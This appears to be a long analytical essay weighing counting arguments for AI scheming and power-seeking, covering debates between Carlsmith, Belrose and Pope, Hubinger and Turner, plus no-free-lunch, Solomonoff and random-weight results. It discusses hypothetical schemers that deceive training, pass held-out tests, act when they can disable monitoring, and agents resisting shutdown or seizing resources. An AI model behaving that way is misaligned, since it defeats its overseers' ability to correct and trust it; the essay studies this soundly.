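Bensinger describes a way of drawing plans, so we can work out how the conclusion depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose each extra bit halves a plan's weight, and an instruction to seize resources adds 20 bits. Adding the instruction then cuts a plan's weight to about a millionth of what it was. If the original plan would work half the time, the instruction can at most double its chances, so the harmless version will be far more common among successful plans. If the original would work one time in a billion, the instruction could raise its chances more than a millionfold, which would outweigh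 the extra length. This supports Bensinger's restriction to very hard tasks, but whether any real task is hard enough is an open question.

Applying the argument to actual AI requires a separate claim, that current methods will produce things more like randomly sampled plans than like the plans of brilliant humans. MIRI's essay argues that human plans depend on detailed machinery in the brain which training doesn't reproduce, and that a system needn't resemble a person to predict people well, just as a weather model needn't resemble a cloud. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* replied that training is closer to sampling from the simple low-loss networks than from all low-loss networks. If so, what matters is which plans those networks tend to produce, and Bensinger's imaginary draw from all writable plans tells us little about that. A language model that learned to plan from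 human text may well start with plans close to human ones and move away from them as reinforcement learning rewards whatever works.

### The parallel argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered Carlsmith by using the same form of argument to reach a false conclusion. A network overfits when it does well on its training data but badly on new data. The parallel argument runs:

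1. Networks must implement fairly specific functions to do well on new data.
2. Networks that overfit can do almost anything on new data.
3. So more of the networks that fit the training data overfit than generalise.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a network that overfits.

Belrose and Pope's example is adding two numbers of up to four digits. Each number has 10,000 possible values, so there are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A function assigns one of these sums to every pair, which gives 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. A training set of 992 problems rules out all but about 10^430,096,561 of them. They could not get standard software to calculate what fraction of the remaining functions answer more than half of the unseen problems correctly. A rough estimate is one in 10^185,000,000. But when Caballero and colleagues trained a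 network on this task in 2022, it generalised.

The prediction fails so badly because counting functions this way amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from examples. For any unseen problem, the functions that fit the training data are divided equally among the 19,999 possible answers, so choosing one of those functions at random is no better than guessing the answer. Picking out one function takes about 1.4 billion bits of information, and 992 answers supply about 14,000, so almost all the rest has to come from inductive bias.

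Belrose and Pope also point out that wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, as long as developers scale the starting weights and step size appropriately. Counting functions would lead us to expect the opposite, because wider networks can represent more functions, most of them bad. They also cite evidence that networks are able to overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained classifiers that were almost perfect on the training data but got under 53% of new cases right, when guessing would get 50%. These bad networks were close in weight space to one found by ordinary training, which got 98.5% right.

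The parallel argument refutes the general rule that training will probably produce whatever is most numerous. This defeats the strict argument as stated, but not every argument that mentions a count.

### The principle of indifference

Inferring probabilities from the number of possibilities relies on the principle of indifference, which gives each possibility equal probability when we know of nothing that favours any of them. Belrose and Pope reject the principle, saying that it works for coins and dice because people make them that way. They also object that the answer changes with how we divide up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, would give any event a 50% chance.

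A standard example is Bas van Fraassen's cube factory, which makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every length is equally likely, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having sides shorter than half a metre. If every face area is equally likely, the chance is 1/4, because such a cube has faces of less than a quarter of a square metre. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8. All three assumptions are about the same cubes, and ignorance alone gives us no reason to choose one over the others.

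Carlsmith, replying to Belrose and Pope's essay, pointed out that it offered no replacement for the principle. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, it seems reasonable to start with a low probability for each of them, even though nobody designed the town to make them equally likely to be the murderer. A replacement would need to explain both this case and why similar reasoning shouldn't give schemers substantial weight.

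This is a fair demand, but goals have no natural units in the way that a town is made up of individual people. "Make paperclips" could count as one goal, or as a million goals that specify different sizes and colours of paperclip, and the probability of scheming would change depending on which count was used.

### Whether goals are parts of a network

Belrose and Pope consider one way to defend the argument for scheming. The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes applying indifference only to the more fundamental of two variables, the one that explains the other. Some writers on AI imagine a "goal slot" inside the system, whose contents direct everything else. If networks had one, goals would explain behaviour, and Huemer's rule might allow indifference over goals but not over functions. The argument for scheming would then hold even though the parallel argument about overfitting failed.

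They therefore argue against goal slots and against what they call goal realism, the view that an AI has a definite inner goal that explains what it does. They instead support goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits that apply in different contexts, and that a goal is a summary people give of the resulting behaviour.

As part of their case, they quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a system able to pursue any goal it is given has to keep information that is useless for its present task and give up shortcuts that work only for that task. Training therefore tends to produce specialised systems.

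Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner score may not work like a goal. In a hospital system, for example, a language model might propose many surgical plans and a classifier might pick the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, they expect the system to choose something odd, such as having the staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the management into cancelling surgery, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score. This is a good reason to doubt that an inner score must lead to scheming, but it is less reassuring about harm in general, since the patients would still go without surgery.

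Belrose and Pope's last example is a frog that snaps at flies. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not make a frog aim at flies rather than at small black dots if the two always went together, and he took this as a problem for Darwin. Belrose and Pope conclude instead that the frog has no exact inner aim, and that selection only needs to produce the right behaviour in situations the frog is likely to meet.

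Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour, as when a person buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to be there and have worked out that the flight will take them. A commenter on the essay in effect applied Yudkowsky's test of shorter predictions to a chess program, saying that "it is trying to win" takes far fewer words than a list of its responses to every position. Belrose later said that the essay wasn't meant to deny that goals would describe some AIs well, which narrows the disagreement.

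Reductionism about goals doesn't remove the problem of unchosen goals either. If a goal is only a summary of behaviour, asking which goal a model has means asking what it will do in conditions nobody has tested. For example, a frog that snaps at black dots feeds itself well when the dots are flies, but it will also snap at pellets if somebody throws them.

### Counting weights instead of functions

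Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of the essay, said people had made a different mistake by counting functions without considering how many weight settings implement each one. Predicting scheming this way would require estimating how much of weight space produces schemers, allowing for equivalent settings, and nobody knew how to do that. Turner also described his own earlier papers, which proved theorems about power-seeking, as irrelevant counting arguments.

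Turner concluded that the arguments give almost no evidence that pretraining followed by light training on human feedback will produce a schemer. Turner was not arguing that alignment is easy, and excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. Developers now train their leading models to work as agents, so the conclusion leaves out much of current practice.

Replying to Belrose and Pope's essay, Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper on learned optimisation, agreed that counting functions is a mistake but denied ever having done it. Hubinger gave the example of data points that lie on a straight line. A huge number of programs memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere, but there are also a huge number of programs for the line, not just one, because one can take a short program and add comments or other material that has no effect.

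Another commenter on the essay illustrated this with numbers. Suppose a network is like a program of exactly one megabyte, or 8 million bits. Storing the training data in a table takes half of those bits and leaves 4 million free, so there are 2^4,000,000 such programs. A simple rule that fits the data takes one kilobyte and leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 programs use it, which is 2^3,992,000 times as many. Counting programs instead of functions therefore changes the prediction from overfitting to generalisation.

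The same calculation follows from a rule Hubinger used in the exchange. If each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a particular program of length L has probability 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the probability. Indifference between 0 and 1 therefore produces a strong bias towards simpler programs. Belrose answered that this is a substantive assumption about which programs are likely, and saw no reason for it to hold for neural networks.

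Counting programs might still favour schemers. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, observed that "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". A program that takes its goal from whatever is in memory needs fewer bits than one that specifies a good goal, and far more programs have some arbitrary goal than a good one. However, a schemer also needs bits for planning and deception. Byrnes replied that the question concerns very capable AI, which will have these abilities anyway, so they don't count against schemers in particular. He accepted that if a system isn't capable of this kind of scheming, counting gives negligible evidence of danger.

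The balance depends on how many bits each component takes up in a real network. Hubinger said he would be happy to count weight settings directly, but that we don't understand them well enough to do so effectively. Belrose replied that "more settings produce schemers" is then an empirical claim that could easily be false. The same is true of the claim that fewer settings do. Researchers can measure such quantities for simple functions in small networks by drawing weights at random, but nobody has done this for scheming.

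### What success on new data can show

Carlsmith's main reply to the essay was that one failed prediction doesn't discredit cautious guessing. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate out, Chinese food is a reasonable guess. The city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week. The same kind of guess would have wrongly picked the cinema, but we still wouldn't be confident that Bob avoided Chinese food. Carlsmith likewise thinks it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained a network, and that finding out networks generalise doesn't settle whether they scheme.

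The comparison slightly understates the connection between overfitting and scheming. Both result from the same training process, and both concern what it does when several solutions fit the data, whereas golf has little to do with food. Carlsmith says a better objection would be to identify a property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but people disagree about whether schemers are simpler.

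A schemer would generalise very well by the usual test. Researchers detect overfitting by checking a network's answers on data held back from training, and a schemer would try to answer those questions correctly too. Neural networks' success on held-out data is strong evidence against memorisation, but it is about equally likely whether or not they are schemers, so it is weak evidence about their motives.

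Other replies concerned how people came to avoid overfitting. One commenter suspected that early attempts at training often went wrong until researchers found methods that worked, so present success doesn't show that the original worry was foolish. Belrose and Pope's own evidence about wider networks gives this some support, since it holds when developers use a particular scaling rule. Scheming would be harder to correct by trial and error, because researchers could see overfitting in their test results, but a schemer's test results would look good.

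Belrose and Pope also wrote that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising as people want, since otherwise it wouldn't be useful. A commenter on the essay called this misleading. When a model generalises badly, developers look at the training data, guess what is missing, collect more varied examples and try again. The good behaviour of the models that reach users therefore partly reflects the developers' skill at predicting what networks will do. Another commenter noted that if a system does the right thing in all the situations it is likely to encounter, in practice this means the situations covered by training. An AI that is more capable than its predecessors, or has more power, will face situations that training didn't cover.

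### Random chords

In May 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong revived the dispute with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. We want the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle. There are at least three reasonable ways to choose the chord:

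- Pick both ends at random on the circle. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer than a side if the other end falls on the arc between the two opposite corners. This is a third of the circle, so the chance is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the half nearer the centre, so the chance is 1/2.
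- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the chance is 1/4.

The writer argued that "a random mind", like "a random chord", has no meaning until someone specifies how to choose it. Describing complicated systems only by their goals distorts them, much as a flat map of the Earth can make Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

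A commenter replied that the chord problem has three moderate answers, while friendly goals are extremely rare under almost any measure. A measure would need very specific information built into it to make them common. The commenter imagined a network with a quadrillion layers. Its weights have a fixed number of digits, so the number of possible settings is finite. The commenter argued that some settings would produce a superintelligence, and that only a vanishing fraction of those would be friendly.

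The writer accepted this as a more reasonable starting point but answered with a comparison from biology. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet legs are common because natural selection favours them. We don't know how hard it is to create a selection process that favours AIs that don't kill us. The writer also objected that reasoning about "almost any measure" is itself a counting argument about measures.

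The reply about measures has some force, because friendliness does seem to take a lot of specifying. But rarity is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The commenter guessed, for illustration, that a random superintelligent network would have a one in 10^9,999 chance of being friendly. Picking out a friendly network at those odds would take about 33,000 bits, or four kilobytes, roughly the information in two pages of plain text. Training data contain vastly more than that, though much of it may be irrelevant to whether a system is friendly. The commenter's guesses, also invented, rose to about 20% after pretraining and perhaps 50% after further training. The increase depends almost entirely on beliefs about training, as the commenter said.

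### What a count can establish

The whole dispute can be put into one equation, in which each probability is the chance that training returns a particular candidate:

P(schemer) ÷ P(non-schemer) = (number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers) × (average probability of each schemer ÷ average probability of each non-schemer)

The strict argument relies on an estimate of the ratio of numbers and assumes that the ratio of probabilities is 1. In the addition example, bad functions outnumbered good ones by about 10^185,000,000 to one, but the difference in probability outweighed this. The ratio of numbers, however large, is therefore not enough to show that a bad outcome is more likely than a good one.

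The equation gives a meaningful answer when we know the sampling process. If somebody draws weights at random until a network fits the training data, the chance of getting a schemer equals the share of fitting weight settings that produce schemers. Bensinger's claim about plans could also be true of plans drawn the way he describes. Both cases still need a further argument to connect the imagined draw to training by gradient descent.

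Without a sampling process, a count can still show that a bad outcome is possible and that a high score doesn't rule it out. That part of Yudkowsky's argument still holds. The hazy argument is still a reason to look for schemers and to ask for evidence before dismissing them, but it can't justify a figure such as 25%, because the same count is compatible with any probability.

The failure of the strict argument also doesn't justify a probability of scheming close to zero. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. An estimate that low requires evidence that training is biased against producing schemers, and they briefly offer some. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also say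 that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. The point about depth has less force for models that write out a chain of thought. Both points are claims about how networks learn, and experiments can test them.

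## What theorems about search and induction establish

Belrose and Pope's parallel argument about overfitting led to the wrong prediction because it weighted every function equally. Several theorems show what follows from particular weightings of functions, programs or goals. Their conclusions are certain if their assumptions hold, so anyone applying one to AI has to check whether its assumptions describe a real training run.

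### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved the best-known of the "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over every possible function, no learning method does better than any other on inputs it hasn't seen. For example, there are 256 functions that assign a 0 or 1 to each of the eight three-bit inputs. Half of the functions that fit the training data give 0 on any unseen input and half give 1, so every method is right half the time on average.

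There are 2⁸, or 256, functions that take three bits and output one bit, because three bits allow eight inputs and each input can map to 0 or 1. If a learner sees the correct outputs for six of the inputs, four functions still fit, one for each way of filling in the two missing outputs. On each unseen input, two of the four output 1 and two output 0. A learner that weights all the functions equally is therefore 50% confident about each unseen output, as it was before it saw any data.

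To do better, the learner has to weight the functions unequally. Suppose each of the six outputs it saw matched the first bit of its input, so one of the four remaining functions is "copy the first bit". The learner uses a code in which this function takes 1 bit to write down and the others take 4 bits each, and it halves a function's weight for every bit. The weights are then 1/2, 1/16, 1/16 and 1/16, which add up to 11/16. The shortest function gets 8/11 of the total, or about 73%. On each unseen input, one of the longer functions gives the same output as the shortest, so the learner is about 82% confident of that output.

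All of this extra confidence comes from the code. If the code had assigned the 1-bit description to the function with the opposite outputs on both unseen inputs, the learner would have been just as confident of the opposite answers. If the four functions are equally likely to be correct, both learners will get half of the unseen outputs right on average.

The same reasoning applies to search. If every way of assigning scores to candidates is equally likely, the scores of the candidates already tried are no help in predicting the rest, and local search does no better on average than trying candidates in a random order. Local search works in practice because similar candidates usually have similar scores.

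Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, takes the general lesson to be that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. (The exact result depends on how one defines the problem and what counts as success, and some definitions are weak enough to allow a method that always succeeds.)

For AI, the theorem rules out the argument that a network must behave well in new situations because its training data contained only good behaviour. It doesn't support the opposite prediction either, because real tasks are not spread evenly over all possible functions. Most functions look like noise, and nobody trains networks to compute them. The theorem leaves open whether a large language model's inductive bias suits the behaviour its developers want.

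### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a set of weights that was meant to work for every pattern a computer could generate. It starts from a universal programming language, meaning one that can express any computation. Imagine feeding the language's interpreter random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and watching what it prints. The prior probability of a sequence x is the chance that the output begins with x:

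M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program once and ignores copies with extra bits on the end. The predicted probability of the next bit after x is the probability of the longer sequence divided by the probability of x. Sequences that short programs can print get most of the weight.

M can also be written as a mixture of predictors. Predictor i starts with a weight w(i) and assigns the sequence a probability μᵢ(x), and M(x) is the sum of w(i) × μᵢ(x) over all the predictors. To compare predictors, charge each of them −log₂ of the probability it gave to whatever happened next. A prediction of 50% for the actual outcome costs 1 bit, and a prediction of 25% costs 2 bits. The regret of the mixture relative to predictor i is the extra cost that the mixture has run up, and it has a fixed limit:

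regret relative to predictor i ≤ −log₂ w(i)

M(x) is a sum of positive terms that includes w(i) × μᵢ(x), so M(x) is at least as large as that term. Taking −log₂ of both sides gives the bound.

If a predictor starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total log loss on any sequence, however long, exceeds that predictor's by at most 10 bits. If the predictor forecasts every bit correctly and with certainty, its own loss is zero. The mixture will then assign the correct bit a probability below one half fewer than ten times, even over a billion bits, because each such mistake adds more than 1 bit to its loss.

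No computer can calculate the sum M exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them. Sterkenburg uses an argument from Hilary Putnam to show that a different formula wouldn't help, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, a program can calculate the predictor's probabilities at each step and print a bit to which it gave no more than 50%. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. One can approximate Solomonoff's predictions by running more programs for longer, but without ever knowing how close the current estimate is.

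The weights also depend on the programming language. Any universal language can run another language's programs through an interpreter. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, switching languages adds at most 1,000 bits to the shortest program for any sequence. Solomonoff's supporters find this reassuring because the limit doesn't grow with the sequence. But 1,000 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and Sterkenburg points out that, for any particular sequence, one can choose a pair of languages that makes the difference arbitrarily large.

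The dispute about scheming ran into the same difficulty over how many bits a goal takes up. Solomonoff's theory doesn't determine how long any goal would be in the "language" of a network's weights, which is quite unlike English or ordinary source code.

### Whether Solomonoff induction explains anything about networks

Sterkenburg thinks Solomonoff's prior is a poor justification for Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, though supporters often present it as one. The proof of the regret bound requires only that every predictor is in the pool with a weight w(i) greater than zero. It doesn't use the fact that shorter programs get more weight. Weights on an infinite list must eventually shrink, or they would add up to more than 1, but the list could be in any order. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that the same family of predictors can be defined as mixtures without mentioning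 program length.

Sterkenburg is also sceptical of using the theory to explain deep learning. A computer can at best approximate Solomonoff induction, and by Putnam's argument every approximation loses the guarantee. Any learning method that a computer can run, even one that always predicts 0, also counts as an approximation for some choice of language and time limit. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how a network will behave from the fact that it approximates Solomonoff induction.

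Defenders of the comparison vary in how much they claim. In passages that Sterkenburg quotes, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) write that Solomonoff's theory "arguably solved the century-old induction problem", and Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for judging practical systems. Mingard and colleagues (2025) are more cautious. When they set a small network's weights at random, the probability of getting a given function fell roughly exponentially with the function's complexity, estimated with a standard compression algorithm. They described an "interesting qualitative similarity" between neural networks and Solomonoff induction, since both allow every hypothesis in principle and strongly favour simple ones.

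Sterkenburg accepts that this finding may be important, but considers it only a starting point for working out which problems the bias suits, which seems right. Mingard and colleagues' result is informative because they specified a measure of complexity, so other researchers can test whether it predicts what networks learn. The connection to Solomonoff adds no further prediction. To work out whether a network will learn goals nobody chose, we would need to know whether the intended behaviour is simple by the measure that applies to real networks, and we can't derive that measure from a universal prior.

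### How much data a random search needs

Another group of theorems concerns Guess and Check, a procedure that draws weights at random until a draw fits the training data. No one could train a useful language model this way, but the procedure is simple enough that researchers can prove how well it generalises. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the central result, that the amount of data needed depends on how likely a single draw is to produce the right function.

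Let p be the probability that a random draw produces exactly the target function. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Each training example gives a bad function a chance of at least ε to make a mistake, so it fits all n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The target function always fits. Guess and Check returns the first draw that fits, so

probability of returning a bad function ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ p

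To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to have

n = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] ÷ ε

To get at most 5% errors with a 1% chance of failure, about 370 examples are enough if one draw in a million hits the target, and about 645 if one in a trillion does. The number of examples needed grows with −log p, where p is the probability that a draw hits the target, so a target can be extremely rare and still be learnable. The same quantity limits the mixture's regret.

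The formula doesn't include the number of weights, which explains how a network with billions of weights can learn from far fewer examples than weights. If every function is equally likely, as in the parallel argument about addition, p is about one in 10^430,100,828. Even if we tolerate errors on half of all problems, the formula then requires about 2 billion examples, but there are only 100 million different problems.

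Pakman and colleagues use this reasoning to reinterpret the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. The hypothesis is that networks generalise because well-generalising solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the correct answers to unseen cases, which the training data don't determine. In the three-bit example, "copy the first bit" generalises perfectly if it is the true rule, but gets both unseen inputs wrong if the true rule gives the opposite answers on them. A large volume of simple functions therefore helps only when the target is also simple.

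The bound offers limited reassurance about AI behaviour. It assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, which stops being true when developers give a system new powers or put it to a new use. It also limits only the overall rate of errors. A model that is right 99.9% of the time could make all its mistakes in the one case in a thousand where it could disable its monitoring. Finally, the proof covers only random draws, but developers train networks by gradient descent.

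### A case where gradient descent beats random draws

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves that the difference between gradient descent and random draws can matter a great deal in matrix factorisation. This is a simplified model of a neural network in which the task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from incomplete information.

The experiments used a five-by-five table of rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of a single row. The learner received 15 measurements, each a weighted sum of the 25 entries. Many tables fit 15 measurements, but a rank-one table of this size has only nine free numbers, so a learner biased towards such tables has a good chance of finding the right one. The model computes its answer by multiplying several matrices together, and some versions also apply a simple function to the entries at each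 stage. The number of matrices is the model's depth, and the size of the inner ones is its width.

The first theorem shows that Guess and Check generalises worse as the model gets wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. For weights drawn from a bell curve, the remaining benefit of the data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width. The proof shows that the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent random numbers, so knowing some combinations of them gives no information about the others, much as six outputs gave no information about the remaining two in the no-free-lunch example.

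An earlier theorem, which Alexander and colleagues restate, shows that gradient descent avoids this problem for models with two matrices and suitable measurements. Starting from very small random weights, it almost always recovers the table, and it becomes more reliable as the model gets wider. Together, the two theorems give what Alexander and colleagues believe is the first proven case in which gradient descent generalises better than Guess and Check.

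Depth has the opposite effect. In their second theorem, the chance that Guess and Check returns a badly generalising solution falls at least as fast as one over the depth. Multiplying many random matrices tends to stretch one direction more than the others, and the difference compounds. If each matrix stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as the others, the product of ten would stretch it nearly 58 times as much. The product therefore ends up close to rank one, which is what this task requires. If the true table had needed all five dimensions, the same bias would have hurt generalisation.

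Both results have substantial restrictions. The theorem about width excludes ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. It also fixes how closely a draw has to fit the data, so Guess and Check might still succeed with a stricter requirement at each width. The theorem about depth requires a rank-one table and a purely linear model, and unlike the other theorem, it rescales the random weights. Neither gives a specific width or depth at which its effect becomes noticeable. The experiments went up to a depth of ten. In them, the trends also appeared with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that neither theorem covers, although gradient descent did somewhat worse there.

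These theorems undermine any simple rule for predicting what training will produce. Turner suggested that a proper argument about scheming would have to estimate how much of weight space produces schemers. In a wide matrix factorisation, even a perfect estimate of this kind would give the wrong prediction, because most of the weight settings that fit the data generalise badly, but gradient descent finds ones that generalise well. Sampling experiments could test whether large networks are more like the wide case or the deep one.

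### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The power-seeking theorems assign weights to goals instead of functions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responded to a disagreement about whether advanced AI would resist being switched off. Some researchers expected it to, because a system can't achieve much once it is off. Others thought they were mistakenly attributing human instincts to machines.

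A small decision tree, based on a Pac-Man example in Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrates the theorems. An agent can go left, which switches it off for good, or right, where it can take either an apple or a cherry. A reward function gives each of the three outcomes a number. Suppose the numbers are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

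| Switched off | Apple | Cherry | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Suppose an agent can go left and be switched off, or go right, stay on, and choose either an apple or a cherry. Any three different numbers can be assigned to these three outcomes as values in six ways, and four of the six favour going right. Each assignment that favours left corresponds to two that favour right, because the highest value can be swapped from being switched off to either the apple or the cherry. If the right-hand path led to a thousand outcomes, the ratio would be a thousand to one.

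Turner and colleagues proved a general version for agents that always choose the best available actions. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. The result follows from the shape of the tree of options and doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

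They also defined power, as the average amount of reward an agent could get from a given state onwards:

power of state s = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × the average, over reward functions, of (best achievable total from s − reward at s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Subtracting the reward at s leaves out what the agent gets for already being there, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average.

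The theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. They also give equal weight to every rearrangement of a reward function, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, since developers usually try to specify good ones. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, the stronger claim that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

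### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They required only that its decisions be retargetable, meaning that rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to shutdown has n different rearrangements that lead elsewhere, and no two settings share a rearrangement, then at least n times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown. An agent that maximises reward is retargetable, but one that always goes left, regardless of its settings, is not.

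"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" argues that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward more readily changes what the trained agent does. Its example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, couldn't learn to leave the first room under any of the reward functions considered, so changing the reward couldn't redirect it to other rooms. A method that explores well can learn to fetch a key from the first room if keys are worth more, or a sword from another room if swords are. By this reasoning, present systems could be harmless because they can't yet carry out the plans that most goals would favour.

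The analysis also shows that the theorem's prediction depends on whether the agent's settings attach values to outcomes or to moves. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose that all of them except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If the settings attach values to outcomes, most settings favour climbing down, because survival leads to many more outcomes. If they attach values directly to the five moves, four fifths of settings favour a move that kills the player. The theorem applies in both cases but gives opposite predictions about survival. To know which prediction applies, we need to know whether the agent chooses moves for their consequences.

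Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this sensitivity into an objection. Suppose developers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the small tree, dividing "switched off" into three states, with a red, green or blue light on the case, would make three fifths of the assignments favour going left. Either developers can solve the problem by adding lights, or a sensible agent wouldn't care about their colour, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. The count has to include only differences that matter to the agent, which requires knowing something about its goals.

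Thorstad's other main objection is that a rearranged reward function may not be one the agent could easily have had. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a robber if the two numbers were swapped. Their honesty still isn't a matter of luck, because their upbringing didn't assign the numbers at random. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that produce a criminal, without making the person any more likely to be one. Training doesn't assign values at random either, which is a good reason not to read "most reward functions" as "most likely".

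Thorstad goes further and expects a highly capable system to learn enough about morality to prefer being switched off to disempowering humanity. The evidence for this is weaker, and includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, now an old model, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A scheming model would also refuse, so the refusal doesn't show that GPT-4o means well. A model's answer about an imaginary case is also a poor guide to what it would do as an agent with a long task and real access to computers.

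An agent that resists shutdown wouldn't necessarily try to take over. Thorstad observes that money would help most people achieve their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. The theorems show that having more options is useful for most of the reward functions counted, but not that an agent would accept enormous harm to other people to get those options.

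### From reward functions to trained networks

Turner came to think that the theorems had little relevance to real training. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the results. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the simplified environments in which the theorems hold.) He described the post as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and called its picture of reward "cripplingly unrealistic".

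The theorems about optimal agents treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, though, reward is a number that determines how each step changes the network's weights. As Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote, reward affects how the network generalises but doesn't guarantee that it will try to get reward in new situations. Several different goals could earn the same reward, as in the mazes where every door was red. If training never included the option of being switched off, we couldn't predict from the reward function alone what the network would do when offered that option.

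Retargetability does not require an optimal agent, but applying it to a trained network still requires showing that changing the reward redirects the network's behaviour in the right way. Turner and Tadepalli proved this for simple decision procedures and argued for it informally for reinforcement learning in the game. For advanced AI, they speculated that a network might learn to pursue goals of its own, and that different rewards would produce different goals. But a language model's behaviour also depends heavily on pretraining, which changing the reward does not alter, so its goals may vary much less than the rewards do.

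The theorems apply more directly to a system that ranks outcomes and plans how to reach them. If nearly all the outcomes it ranks highly require it to keep running, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without anything like a human fear of death. We can't determine from the mathematics whether training produces such systems, or how they would rank being switched off against harming the people who wanted to switch them off.

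## Experiments that pick network weights at random

For small networks, researchers can measure how likely each function is before any search begins, whereas counting arguments usually have to rely on assumptions about this. To measure it, researchers set all the weights at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat many times. They often then test whether gradient descent finds the same functions.

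### Which functions random weights produce

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran this experiment on their network with seven yes-or-no inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. In their largest sample, of ten billion weight settings, some functions came up many times. If every function were equally likely, the chance of getting any function even twice would have been less than one in a billion billion.

The frequencies fitted a rule where the second most common function is half as likely as the most common, the third is a third as likely, and so on. By this rule, the most common function should appear in about 1% of draws, and the rarest should be about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Ten billion draws can't reveal probabilities much below one in ten billion, so most of that range is extrapolated.

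The functions that random weights produced most often were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured how far a standard compression method could shorten it. All the high-probability functions compressed well. Other measures of complexity, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. The choice of distribution for the weights made very little difference.

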